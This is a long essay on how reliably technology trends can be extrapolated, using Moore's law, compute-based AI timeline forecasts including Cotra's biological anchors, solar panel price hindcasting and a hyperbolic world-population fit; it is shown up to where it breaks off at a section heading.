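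Engineers who made more specific predictions often did worse than the trend line. Chip makers print their patterns with light, a process called photolithography, and many expected it to reach its limit by the mid-1980s. Some spent heavily on replacements. Moore pointed to electron beams and X-rays in 1975. But engineers kept improving ordinary photolithography, and manufacturers still print with light, although since 2019 they have used extreme ultraviolet light for some of the finest layers.

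So chips are a good example of a predictable total with unpredictable details. It is less clear why the total was so predictable.

### Three explanations for the regularity

Many small improvements may have averaged out, so that a late one mattered little when others arrived early. This fits Mollick's description of chip size and line width as improving through slow, steady refinement instead of particular breakthroughs. But Moore's breakdown shows that the average depended on only three large factors, and the rate roughly halved when one of them ran out.

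Another explanation is that the forecast became a target. The Computer History Museum's *2015* says it became self-fulfilling, and Intel's *Press Kit* credits it with guiding the industry. From the 1990s the industry published formal roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. Lens makers and chip makers could then work towards the same year. The last international roadmap in that series came out in 2016.

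The industry's use of Moore's estimate as a target can't explain the trend's early years. Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his estimate. Mollick says companies began to do so in the early 1980s because of competition from Japan. American manufacturers tried to add advanced features to the 64-kilobit memory chip, and almost all of them ran into delays. A few years earlier, this would have postponed the whole generation of chips, but Japanese companies upgraded their previous design and released it on time, almost two years ahead of most American rivals. Companies learned that releasing a chip late and attempting too large an advance were both ruinous.

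The third explanation is that companies kept hiring more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep density growing at the same pace. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each as productive as researchers are now, density would double every 36 years instead of every two.

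Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* finds this less surprising than Bloom and colleagues do. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. The commentary questions the expectation that this should take the same effort as the first doubling. This is a fair objection to the claim that ideas have become "harder" to find, but it makes no difference to forecasting, because on either reading the smooth curve depended on a growing research budget.

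I think these explanations fit together, and that research effort is the best measured of them. Competition and shared targets gave companies a reason to keep raising their research budgets, and the larger budgets paid for the many improvements. The trend was therefore less automatic than it looks on the graph. It could have ended if chips had reached physical limits or if customers had stopped paying for better ones.

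### Testing the gas analogy

Kurzweil's comparison of technology to gas pressure is a version of the averaging explanation. The typical error in an average of $N$ independent contributions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so its pressure varies by only a few parts in a trillion. Physicists also have a theory they can use to derive the pressure from the motion of the molecules and to predict when the calculation will fail.

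Companies are far fewer, and they copy each other. Suppose each company's progress varies by a typical amount $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two companies is $\rho$. The typical error in the average is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

With 100 independent companies, the error is a tenth of $\sigma$. With a correlation of just 0.1 between them, it is a third of $\sigma$, and even a million companies would barely reduce it further. The American memory makers, for example, made similar bets and were late together. The Japanese companies kept the generation on schedule because they had made a different bet.

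Unlike gas molecules, chip makers also adjusted their plans to match a published forecast. This can make a technology trend smoother than independent chance would, but only while companies believe in the target and can afford to meet it. Kurzweil is right that a total can be more predictable than its parts, but we can't infer from the comparison with a gas that a technology trend will last.

### What stalled and what continued

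In 1965 Moore argued that crowded chips would not overheat, because smaller components could run faster while using the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974 that engineers call *Dennard scaling*. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor $k$, and the chip switches $k$ times as fast, each transistor's power use and area both fall by a factor of $k^2$, so the heat per unit of area stays the same.

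Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s. Engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage, because the transistors leaked too much current when they were supposed to be off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrinking and speedup would multiply the heat per unit of area by $k^2$. So manufacturers mostly stopped raising the *clock speed*, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel sold a 3.8-gigahertz processor in 2004, and in 2025 the fastest ordinary desktop processors peaked at about 6 gigahertz. If clock speeds had doubled every two years from 2004, they would have reached about 5,500 gigahertz.

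Transistor counts kept rising, from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 184 billion in Apple's M3 Ultra in 2025. That is about 26 doublings in 54 years, or one every 2.1 years. The M3 Ultra joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so it is arguably more than one chip, but counting only one piece would remove just one doubling.

Someone who extrapolated "computer speed" in 2000 would have been badly wrong about clock speed and roughly right about transistor counts. The stall in clock speed mattered less for AI than it might have because a neural network's calculations can run in parallel on many processors, which the graphs available in 2000 did not show.

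### From computing power to a date

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that the human brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations a second. He based this on the retina, the part of the brain whose calculations he understood best. Extending the trend in computing power, he predicted that supercomputers would reach this level by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that supercomputers reached it in 2008. Moravec's forecast of computing power was right to within about two years, but human-level AI did not follow. In 1999 he had already moved his date for human-level AI to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

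Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's. In 2001 he expected a \$1,000 computer to reach that level in 2023, and he expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s.

A simple calculation shows how much such a disagreement matters. If computing power doubles every $T$ years, multiplying the requirement by 1,000 delays the date by

$$T \log_2 1000 \approx 10T.$$

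With a doubling time of two years, a thousandfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast date by 20 years, from 2010 to 2030 for example, even though the trend is the same. With a doubling time of one year, the delay is only ten years, so people who expect fast growth tend to worry less about the exact requirement.

Kurzweil also expected the trend to continue at the same pace after machines matched people, so that by 2049 a \$1,000 computer would have ten billion times the power of a brain. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the graph wouldn't bend upwards once machines could do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that faster research was what would keep the trend on track. Yudkowsky thought this was graph worship, because human thought had produced the trend and would no longer be setting the pace. Bloom and colleagues' findings make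 Kurzweil's answer more reasonable, since the trend already needs ever more research to continue, but the graph alone could not show which of them was right.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the most detailed forecast of this kind. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the debate, said the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Moravec had estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model. Training is the calculation that produces a model, and it is much larger than the calculation needed to run one. Cotra measured it in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations.

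She based several guesses about the requirement on the brain, assuming the algorithms of 2020. The *lifetime* anchor counts the calculations a brain performs from birth to age 32. The *evolution* anchor counts the calculations of every nervous system since the first neurons. Three *neural network* anchors assume a model that does about as much calculation as a brain, and differ in how long the model runs before it gets feedback on its performance. The *genome* anchor assumes a model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The requirements and weights below come from a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group.

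| Anchor | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Year reached at 3.6× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short | $10^{32}$ | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long | $10^{37}$ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
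| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the chance that all the anchors are too low. The two columns of years are simple projections from about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, the scale of the language model GPT-3. They assume two growth rates for *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The slower rate is close to what Cotra expected for the early 2020s, and the faster one matches later data.

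Her own dates were later than the slower column suggests, because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and eventually reach limits. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Putting all this together gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

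### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about Moore's law and advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks it is a mistake to predict the date of machine intelligence from trends in computing power. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of only the first. A better estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't help, because engineers may build AI that uses computation quite differently.

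He compares forecasting AI from computing power to forecasting it from electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks comparing computing power only looks more sensible because people know less about how brains and future AIs use it. He also challenges Cotra's assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed. He reckons this implies that someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He finds that absurd, since researchers in 2006 could hardly train a network with a dozen layers.

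One reply to Yudkowsky's complaint about unknown methods is that the forecast works as a rough upper limit on the arrival date. Epoch AI describes training a single enormous model as an unusually brute-force approach. If that approach would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford it, and a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. This answers much of the complaint, but it depends on brute force working. Yudkowsky also doubted that, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3.

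So far, adding computing power has worked better than Yudkowsky expected. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that progress since 2020 came largely from more computing power, that the scaling laws linking it to training error mostly held, and that no new paradigm replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky also expected AI well before 2050, partly because he thought researchers would look for a more efficient approach if the existing one was going to take that long. Alexander thinks he was right that the Bio Anchors forecast was too late.

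Yudkowsky also cites a joke rule, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median of 2050 fits the rule, and so does Kurzweil's forecast from around 2000. Kurzweil's forecast now looks better than most from its time, so a thirty-year forecast isn't necessarily a bad one.

A forecasting tournament produced some of the clearest evidence that the dispute is about whether affordable computing leads to transformative AI, not about the trend in computing itself. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took estimates of computing prices and spending from superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, and put them into Cotra's model. The model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster, asked directly, gave 3.75%. Most of them evidently thought an affordable training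 run was less likely to lead to a transformed world than the model assumes.

### How the forecasts have fared

In 2010 Kurzweil scored 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. When he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, the volunteers judged about half plainly false and about a quarter true or mostly true.

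The gap between 86% and less than half shows how much the score depends on who assigns it, especially when a prediction is loosely worded. The drop between 2009 and 2019 is what one would expect from a longer lead time. Many of these predictions were also about how people would use computers, and a trend in computing power is little help in predicting that.

Kurzweil's hardware date for the brain was also wrong. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about \$1,600, performs roughly $8 \times 10^{13}$ standard operations a second. Per \$1,000, that is about 1/400 of Kurzweil's target, or about 1/40 if one counts the less precise operations that neural networks can use. Yet his date for human-level AI could still prove right and no longer looks eccentric. Moravec forecast hardware accurately but got the date for AI wrong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff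 Model* judges the method's record "surprisingly good" compared with what most people were saying at the time. That comparison seems fair, but a date can also look good because two errors cancelled out.

Cotra's inputs are easier to check than her conclusion. Alexander reports a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was in expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured improvement was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, a gap that compounds to a factor of about 230 over five years.

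The error came from a part of the report that Cotra acknowledged she had given little attention. Her main source compared six image-recognition models and found that the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and her source had measured an easy one. Even halving every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year, would have been too slow.

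Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Ajeya Cotra's model for treating inputs such as the growth rate as single values. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimate of the computing power required covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. She therefore allowed for great uncertainty in the requirement but not in the growth rate, which caused most of the error. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

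When Crox put the measured growth rates into a successor model by Tom Davidson, which also includes AI speeding up its own development, the median date moved from the early 2040s to 2030. Alexander points out that the 2030 date matches current opinion, but the people who hold that opinion have seen the same data, so the match is not independent confirmation.

At the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had followed by late 2026. This first test counts mildly against the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest and to which Cotra gave only 5% of the weight. The next three anchors, which together carry more than half the weight, fall between 2029 and 2031 if growth continues at the same rate.

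## Solar panel prices: measuring how far a trend can be trusted

The biggest error in Cotra's forecast came from a growth rate that she entered as a single number. Solar panels are a good case for estimating how wrong such a rate is likely to be, because their price record goes back decades and two Oxford researchers, J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, have tested the same forecasting method on dozens of other products.

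In 1956 a solar panel cost \$256 for each watt it could generate in full sunlight, or about \$1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to \$0.82. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ask what someone in 2013 could say about the price in 2030. Their method extends the price trend and uses the errors of many earlier forecasts to estimate how far off the result might be. It avoids Popper's objection because it doesn't require foreseeing any innovations.

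### A random walk with drift

If a price falls by the same percentage every year, its logarithm falls in a straight line. Real prices depart from any such line, and the forecast depends on how the forecaster models those departures. The forecaster can treat them as temporary and expect a price above the line this year to return to it. Alternatively, the forecaster can use a *random walk with drift*, the pattern of steady yearly steps and accumulating shocks from the first section. In that model, if a shortage of silicon makes panels more expensive this year, the next step starts from the higher price.

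Let $y_t$ be the natural logarithm of the price in year $t$. Then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift and $n_t$ is that year's shock. The typical size of a shock, its standard deviation, is $K$. For solar panels from 1980 to 2013 the drift was −0.10, a fall of about 9.5% a year. $K$ was 0.15, so the price typically ended a year about 15% above or below where the drift alone would have taken it.

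Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk because it forecast better than a fitted line, especially over short lead times. It is also simple to use, since the forecaster just applies the average yearly change to the latest price, once for each year ahead. That average depends only on the first and last prices in the record, because the prices in between cancel out.

### Where the error formula comes from

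Suppose a forecaster has $m$ past yearly changes and wants the price $\tau$ years ahead. The estimated drift is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m},$$

and the forecast is $y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau$. The actual log price will be $y_t + \mu\tau$ plus all the shocks that arrive in the meantime, so the forecast error is

$$\underbrace{n_{t+1} + \dots + n_{t+\tau}}_{\text{future shocks}} + \underbrace{\tau(\mu - \hat{\mu})}_{\text{wrong rate}}.$$

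The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and variances of independent shocks add up. The $\tau$ future shocks therefore contribute $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is an average over $m$ past steps, so its variance is $K^2/m$. Extending it over $\tau$ years multiplies any mistake by $\tau$, and the variance by $\tau^2$. Past shocks cause the mistake in the rate and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and we can add them:

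$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$. When a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, error in the estimated rate adds more variance than future shocks do. With 33 past changes, most of the variance in a 17-year forecast comes from future shocks. With only five past changes, a 20-year forecast gets 20 units of variance from future shocks and 80 from error in the estimated rate. The total is 100, so the typical error is ten times the typical shock in one year.

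The second term also limits how sure a forecaster can be about the direction of a trend. Confidence that a price will end up lower keeps growing with lead time only if the drift is known exactly. With an estimated drift, the expected fall divided by its typical error never exceeds

$$\frac{|\mu|}{K}\sqrt{m}.$$

With solar's drift and $K$ but only five past changes, this is about 1.5. That leaves roughly a 7% chance that the price won't fall, however far ahead the forecaster looks. The true chance would be somewhat higher, since five changes also give a poor estimate of $K$.

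The formula allows for a forecaster who has misjudged the rate, but it has no term for a rate that changes.

### Testing the formula on the past

*Hindcasting* means making forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk. Most of them came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. From every possible past year for each technology, they estimated the drift from the previous six years of prices and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

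Errors are typically much larger for transistors than for milk. To compare them, the researchers divided each error by the $K$ estimated from the same six years. If the formula is right, these scaled errors should all grow with lead time in the same way, and they did. Some of the series contain trend breaks, so the errors include the effect of the breaks in this sample.

However, the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond explain this by *autocorrelation*: a share $\theta$ of each year's shock carries over into the next year, so good years tend to follow good years and the shocks cancel out less. If $A$ stands for the bracket in the simple formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance becomes

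$$K^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}A - 1\right)\right].$$

Setting $\theta$ to zero gives back the simple formula. With $\theta = 0.63$, the variance at long lead times is nearly twice as large.

The researchers chose $\theta = 0.63$ because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they estimated $\theta$ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, and a model with that value failed their statistical tests. So the hindcasts test how errors grow with lead time, but they are a weaker test of the errors' overall size, which the researchers partly fitted to the same errors. The adjustment was still modest, because they fitted only one number to thousands of forecasts.

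The 6,391 forecasts also overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. A forecast made in 1980 for 1995 shares most of its shocks with one made in 1981 for 1996. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running their procedure on simulated data and comparing the results. Long series count for much more than short ones. The record for American milk covers 79 years and, by their counting rule, supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally didn't change the overall pattern, but this can't make up for the shortage of long records. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough to test a 20-year forecast, and milk supplies almost half of the forecasts that far ahead.

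### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because the data didn't show a statistically significant fall in cost. The table gives some of their estimates, with drift and $K$ in logarithms.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift per year | Typical shock ($K$) | Kept in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | Yes |
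| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | 0.07 | No |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | No |

Nuclear and solar power are about the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical use of solar cells was on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. Since then, solar panels have become thousands of times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled. Part of that increase went toward greater safety, which a price per kilowatt-hour doesn't measure.

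Nuclear power isn't really a failure of trend extrapolation, because extending its rising costs would have given better forecasts than the experts made. Their forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But in 1958 neither nuclear nor solar power had a cost record to extend, so the method could not have shown which would get cheaper. It becomes useful only after a technology's costs have started to show a trend.

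The selection is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have done. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive again might be missing from the test, even though it is the kind of case a forecaster would have got wrong. It is hard to say how much this makes the method look better than it is. Among the 13 technologies they dropped, only crude oil and nuclear power had a positive drift. Most of the others, such as cane sugar and gas pipelines, had costs that fell too slowly or too erratically to be included.

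The remaining 53 are also an unusual sample. The database classes 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it stops before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's raw materials.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, they found some evidence that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although they had little data on forecasts that long. We would expect this if some of these trends were levelling off.

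They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. On average, $K$ rises by about 0.76 for every extra unit of yearly improvement. A fast trend moves further in a decade, but its forecast is therefore not much more certain relative to the size of the move.

The data measure costs, which are comparable between years only if the product stays the same. Televisions got much better over the decades, but the price per set doesn't reflect that. A technology's abilities are even harder to measure, and the hindcasts don't test whether they also follow a random walk with drift. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of the Oxford group's models of costs and performance. The Oxford Martin School's *Doyne Farmer* page describes a new programme that will extend this work to how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

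### The forecast for 2030

The solar forecast uses the 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with $\mu = -0.10$, $K = 0.15$ and $\theta = 0.63$. It looks 17 years ahead:

1. The median price is $0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17}$, or \$0.15 a watt in 2013 dollars.
2. The simple formula gives $17 + 17^2/33 = 25.8$ units of variance.
3. Autocorrelation raises this to 47.4 units.
4. Multiplying by $K^2$ gives 1.07, so the standard deviation of the log price is 1.03.
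5. Two standard deviations correspond to a factor of about 7.9 in either direction. The 95% range therefore runs from \$0.02 to \$1.18.
6. A price of \$0.82 or more in 2030 would be 1.65 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of that is 5%.

Without autocorrelation, the range would be \$0.03 to \$0.69, and the chance that prices don't fall would be only 1.3%. The estimate of the risk a cautious planner would care about most therefore depends heavily on the fitted value of $\theta$.

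The same arithmetic can compare two technologies. Suppose a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price has no trend. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after $\ln 3 / 0.10 \approx 11$ years, in 2024. If the rival's price is volatile, the outcome is less certain, but the date at which the odds are even stays the same.

### What panels have cost since

The forecast, made 12 years earlier, gave a median price of \$0.25 for 2025, with a 95% range of \$0.05 to \$1.27. Panel prices now differ so much between markets that the result depends on which market is used. SolarTech's *Solar Module Prices 2025* (2025), a vendor's guide, gives prices for exports from China and for sales in Europe. PV Tech's *PERC module prices up 20% in the US* (2026) puts the average American price at about \$0.28 in November 2025 and slightly higher in February 2026. The following comparison uses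 general US inflation of about 36% from 2013 to 2025.

| Market in 2025 | Price per watt | In 2013 dollars | Chance the forecast gave to a price this low or lower | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, for export | \$0.087 | \$0.06 | 5% | SolarTech |
| Europe | €0.095–0.110 | \$0.08–0.09 | 8–11% | SolarTech |
| United States | \$0.28 | \$0.21 | 41% | PV Tech |

The European price is probably the fairest comparison. American prices reflect tariffs and domestic-content rules as well as the cost of making a panel. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins Farmer and Lafond's figures to a European price index to continue the global series, because other data are scarce.

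The median forecast for 2025 was about three times the actual European price. Prices fell by roughly 17% a year instead of 9.5%, and by 2025 they were already below the median forecast for 2030. The forecast correctly predicted that prices would fall, and the actual price was within its range. This supports the method only mildly, because the top of the range was 26 times the bottom, and it would have been hard for the price to fall outside it. Under the forecast, a price as far from the median as Europe's should occur about one time in five.

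Some of the fall may not last. According to SolarTech, many manufacturers were selling at or below cost, and analysts expected prices to rise as the weakest manufacturers left the market. PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* (2026) adds that expensive silver, used in the cells, is pushing costs up. Panels are also only part of the cost of solar electricity, so a company that correctly expected cheap panels could still have misjudged its electricity bill. The average cost of solar electricity over a plant's lifetime rose slightly in 2025, to \$44 per megawatt-hour, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US\$44/MWh* (2026).

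### Does time or production lower the price?

In the random walk model, cost depends only on time, as it does in Moore's law. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on how many units an industry has made. In his *experience curve*, unit cost is proportional to $x^{-b}$, where $x$ is cumulative production, so each doubling of $x$ cuts the cost by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-b}$.

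If Wright's law holds, a government can make panels cheaper by buying more of them, but if cost depends only on time, it might as well wait. Past data rarely show which law is right, because the two make similar predictions when production grows exponentially. At a growth rate $g$, Wright's law predicts that the log cost will fall by $bg$ each year, which is a steady drift like the one Moore's law predicts. Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several such laws in 2013 on nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond, and found that Moore's and Wright's laws performed best, with similar accuracy. In *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (2018), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues built distributional forecasts from experience curves for 51 products. The forecasts worked reasonably well, and the analysis helped explain why they often resemble a simple exponential.

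Despite the solar industry's rapid growth after 2013, a forecaster using Wright's law would have ended up further from the European price of panels than one who extended the trend in time, even knowing exactly how much solar the world would build. Over the previous three decades, solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year while prices fell by a tenth a year, which implies a cut of about 18% for each doubling. Installed capacity was about 0.14 terawatts at the end of 2013. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports more than 2.95 terawatts at the end of 2025, an increase of about 4.4 doublings, which would have brought the price down to roughly \$0.35. Prices fell faster per doubling than before, which neither law predicted.

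### Experts and official scenarios

Technology forecasts come more often from experts than from formulas. In *expert elicitation*, interviewers ask specialists for a range of future costs and how likely each part of the range is. Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast with two such studies. In one, the experts' ranges looked narrower than theirs, but the experts were forecasting the full cost of electricity, not just panel prices. In the other, the experts' estimates of the probability that panels would cost less than \$0.30 in 2030 were broadly similar to the trend method's estimate of about 75%.

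In 2021, Meng, Way and colleagues published a more direct comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, checking older forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. The models did better overall, and the experts generally gave narrower ranges. But for almost every technology, both kinds of forecast underestimated progress.

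This is the opposite of the small bias that Farmer and Lafond found at long lead times. The samples are very different, since one covers energy technologies during years of strong government support and the other is mostly chemicals from several decades earlier. Correcting solar forecasts using the chemical record would have made them worse. Still, both studies suggest that people should distrust narrow forecast ranges, whoever produces them.

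Official scenarios for how much solar the world would install were also too low. In 2014 the International Energy Agency published an optimistic scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. By 2024 solar already supplied about 6%, or 1.9 trillion of 31 trillion kilowatt-hours. For solar to supply only 16% in 2050, its share would have to grow by less than 4% a year from 2024.

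The official scenario assumed that solar growth would slow too much, but simply extending the trend erred in the other direction by assuming it wouldn't slow at all. Farmer and Lafond calculated that, at the growth rates of the time, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a rough projection and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Electricity generation uses about 40% of the world's primary energy, so solar's 6% share of electricity is only about 2.5% of the total. Solar would have to grow eightfold in three years to reach 20%.

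### Why fitted S-curves level off too soon

Fitting an S-curve allows for growth to slow down and uses the data to estimate when. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), shows that fits to early data usually put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort simulated thousands of S-curves with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted each one using only the early data. When the technology had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median estimate was 40% of the correct value. The bias lasted until the technology had reached 30–40% of that ceiling.

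A low ceiling with fast initial growth fits early data almost as well as a high ceiling with slower growth, and in the simulations the fit tended to give the low ceiling. A different and very common fitting method gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the correct value to 20 times as much.

Wagenvoort thinks this helps explain why forecasters have kept underestimating solar power. But it can only explain forecasts made by fitting S-curves, and many official scenarios depend mainly on assumptions about policy. He also proposes a correction, which simulates new curves with the estimated growth and noise, measures the bias in them, and adjusts the original ceiling to match. For solar it gives about 9 terawatts by 2030, compared with 6.7 in the International Energy Agency's net-zero scenario. According to Jäger-Waldau, the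 world installed almost 0.7 terawatts in 2025, over 15% more than the year before. If yearly installations keep growing by 15%, the total will reach around 8.4 terawatts by 2030, and if they stay level, about 6.5. These sources count capacity in slightly different ways, so the comparison is rough. The correction works less well on noisy data, and solar's record is noisier than the simulations in which it performed well. Wagenvoort calls these applications exploratory.

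A later chapter of the thesis uses the growth of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, to give a probability to each possible future for solar, rather than relying on a single fitted ceiling. For 2050 the median is 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), an updated version, gives a median of about 85 and a range of 18 to 290. The median hardly changed, but the ratio between the top and bottom of the range fell from 36 to 16, so the stated uncertainty evidently depends a good deal on modelling choices.

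Even the bottom of either range is well above the 7.7 petawatt-hours in the typical scenario from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's latest full report. But the 120 technologies had all reached at least 80% of their eventual ceiling, so the sample leaves out those that stalled early. Like the cost data, it comes mostly from technologies that succeeded, so a forecaster who uses it in 2026 has to assume that solar power will succeed too.

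## World population: a trend that fitted for decades and then failed

Most of the trends that Farmer, Lafond and Wagenvoort studied belong to products that kept improving, so they are little help in understanding how a long, well-fitting trend ends. World population is a better case. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and the journal *Science* published their result. They fitted the formula

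$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. As $t$ approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The decimal corresponds to Friday 13 November 2026. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, so naming the day was presumably a joke.

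### Why the curve reaches infinity

In the usual biological model, crowding slows growth and the population follows an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike flies, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and might therefore grow faster.

If a population grows exponentially, its growth rate and doubling time stay the same. Only a finite number of doublings fit in before any given date, so the population is always finite. In *hyperbolic growth*, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population:

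$$\frac{dN}{dt} = cN^2.$$

The reciprocal $1/N$ falls at the constant rate $c$, so it reaches zero on a definite date, when $N$ becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half of the time that remains. With 66 years left in 1960, the first doubling would take about 33 years, the next about 17 and the next about 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into 66 years. The fitted exponent of 0.99 changes these numbers only slightly.

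According to von Foerster and colleagues' formula, the population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1960, and would double another five times by the end of 2024. They thought they were extrapolating modestly because 2026 lay only 4% beyond the end of their record, but that figure measures time rather than population growth.

### The right total with the wrong growth rate

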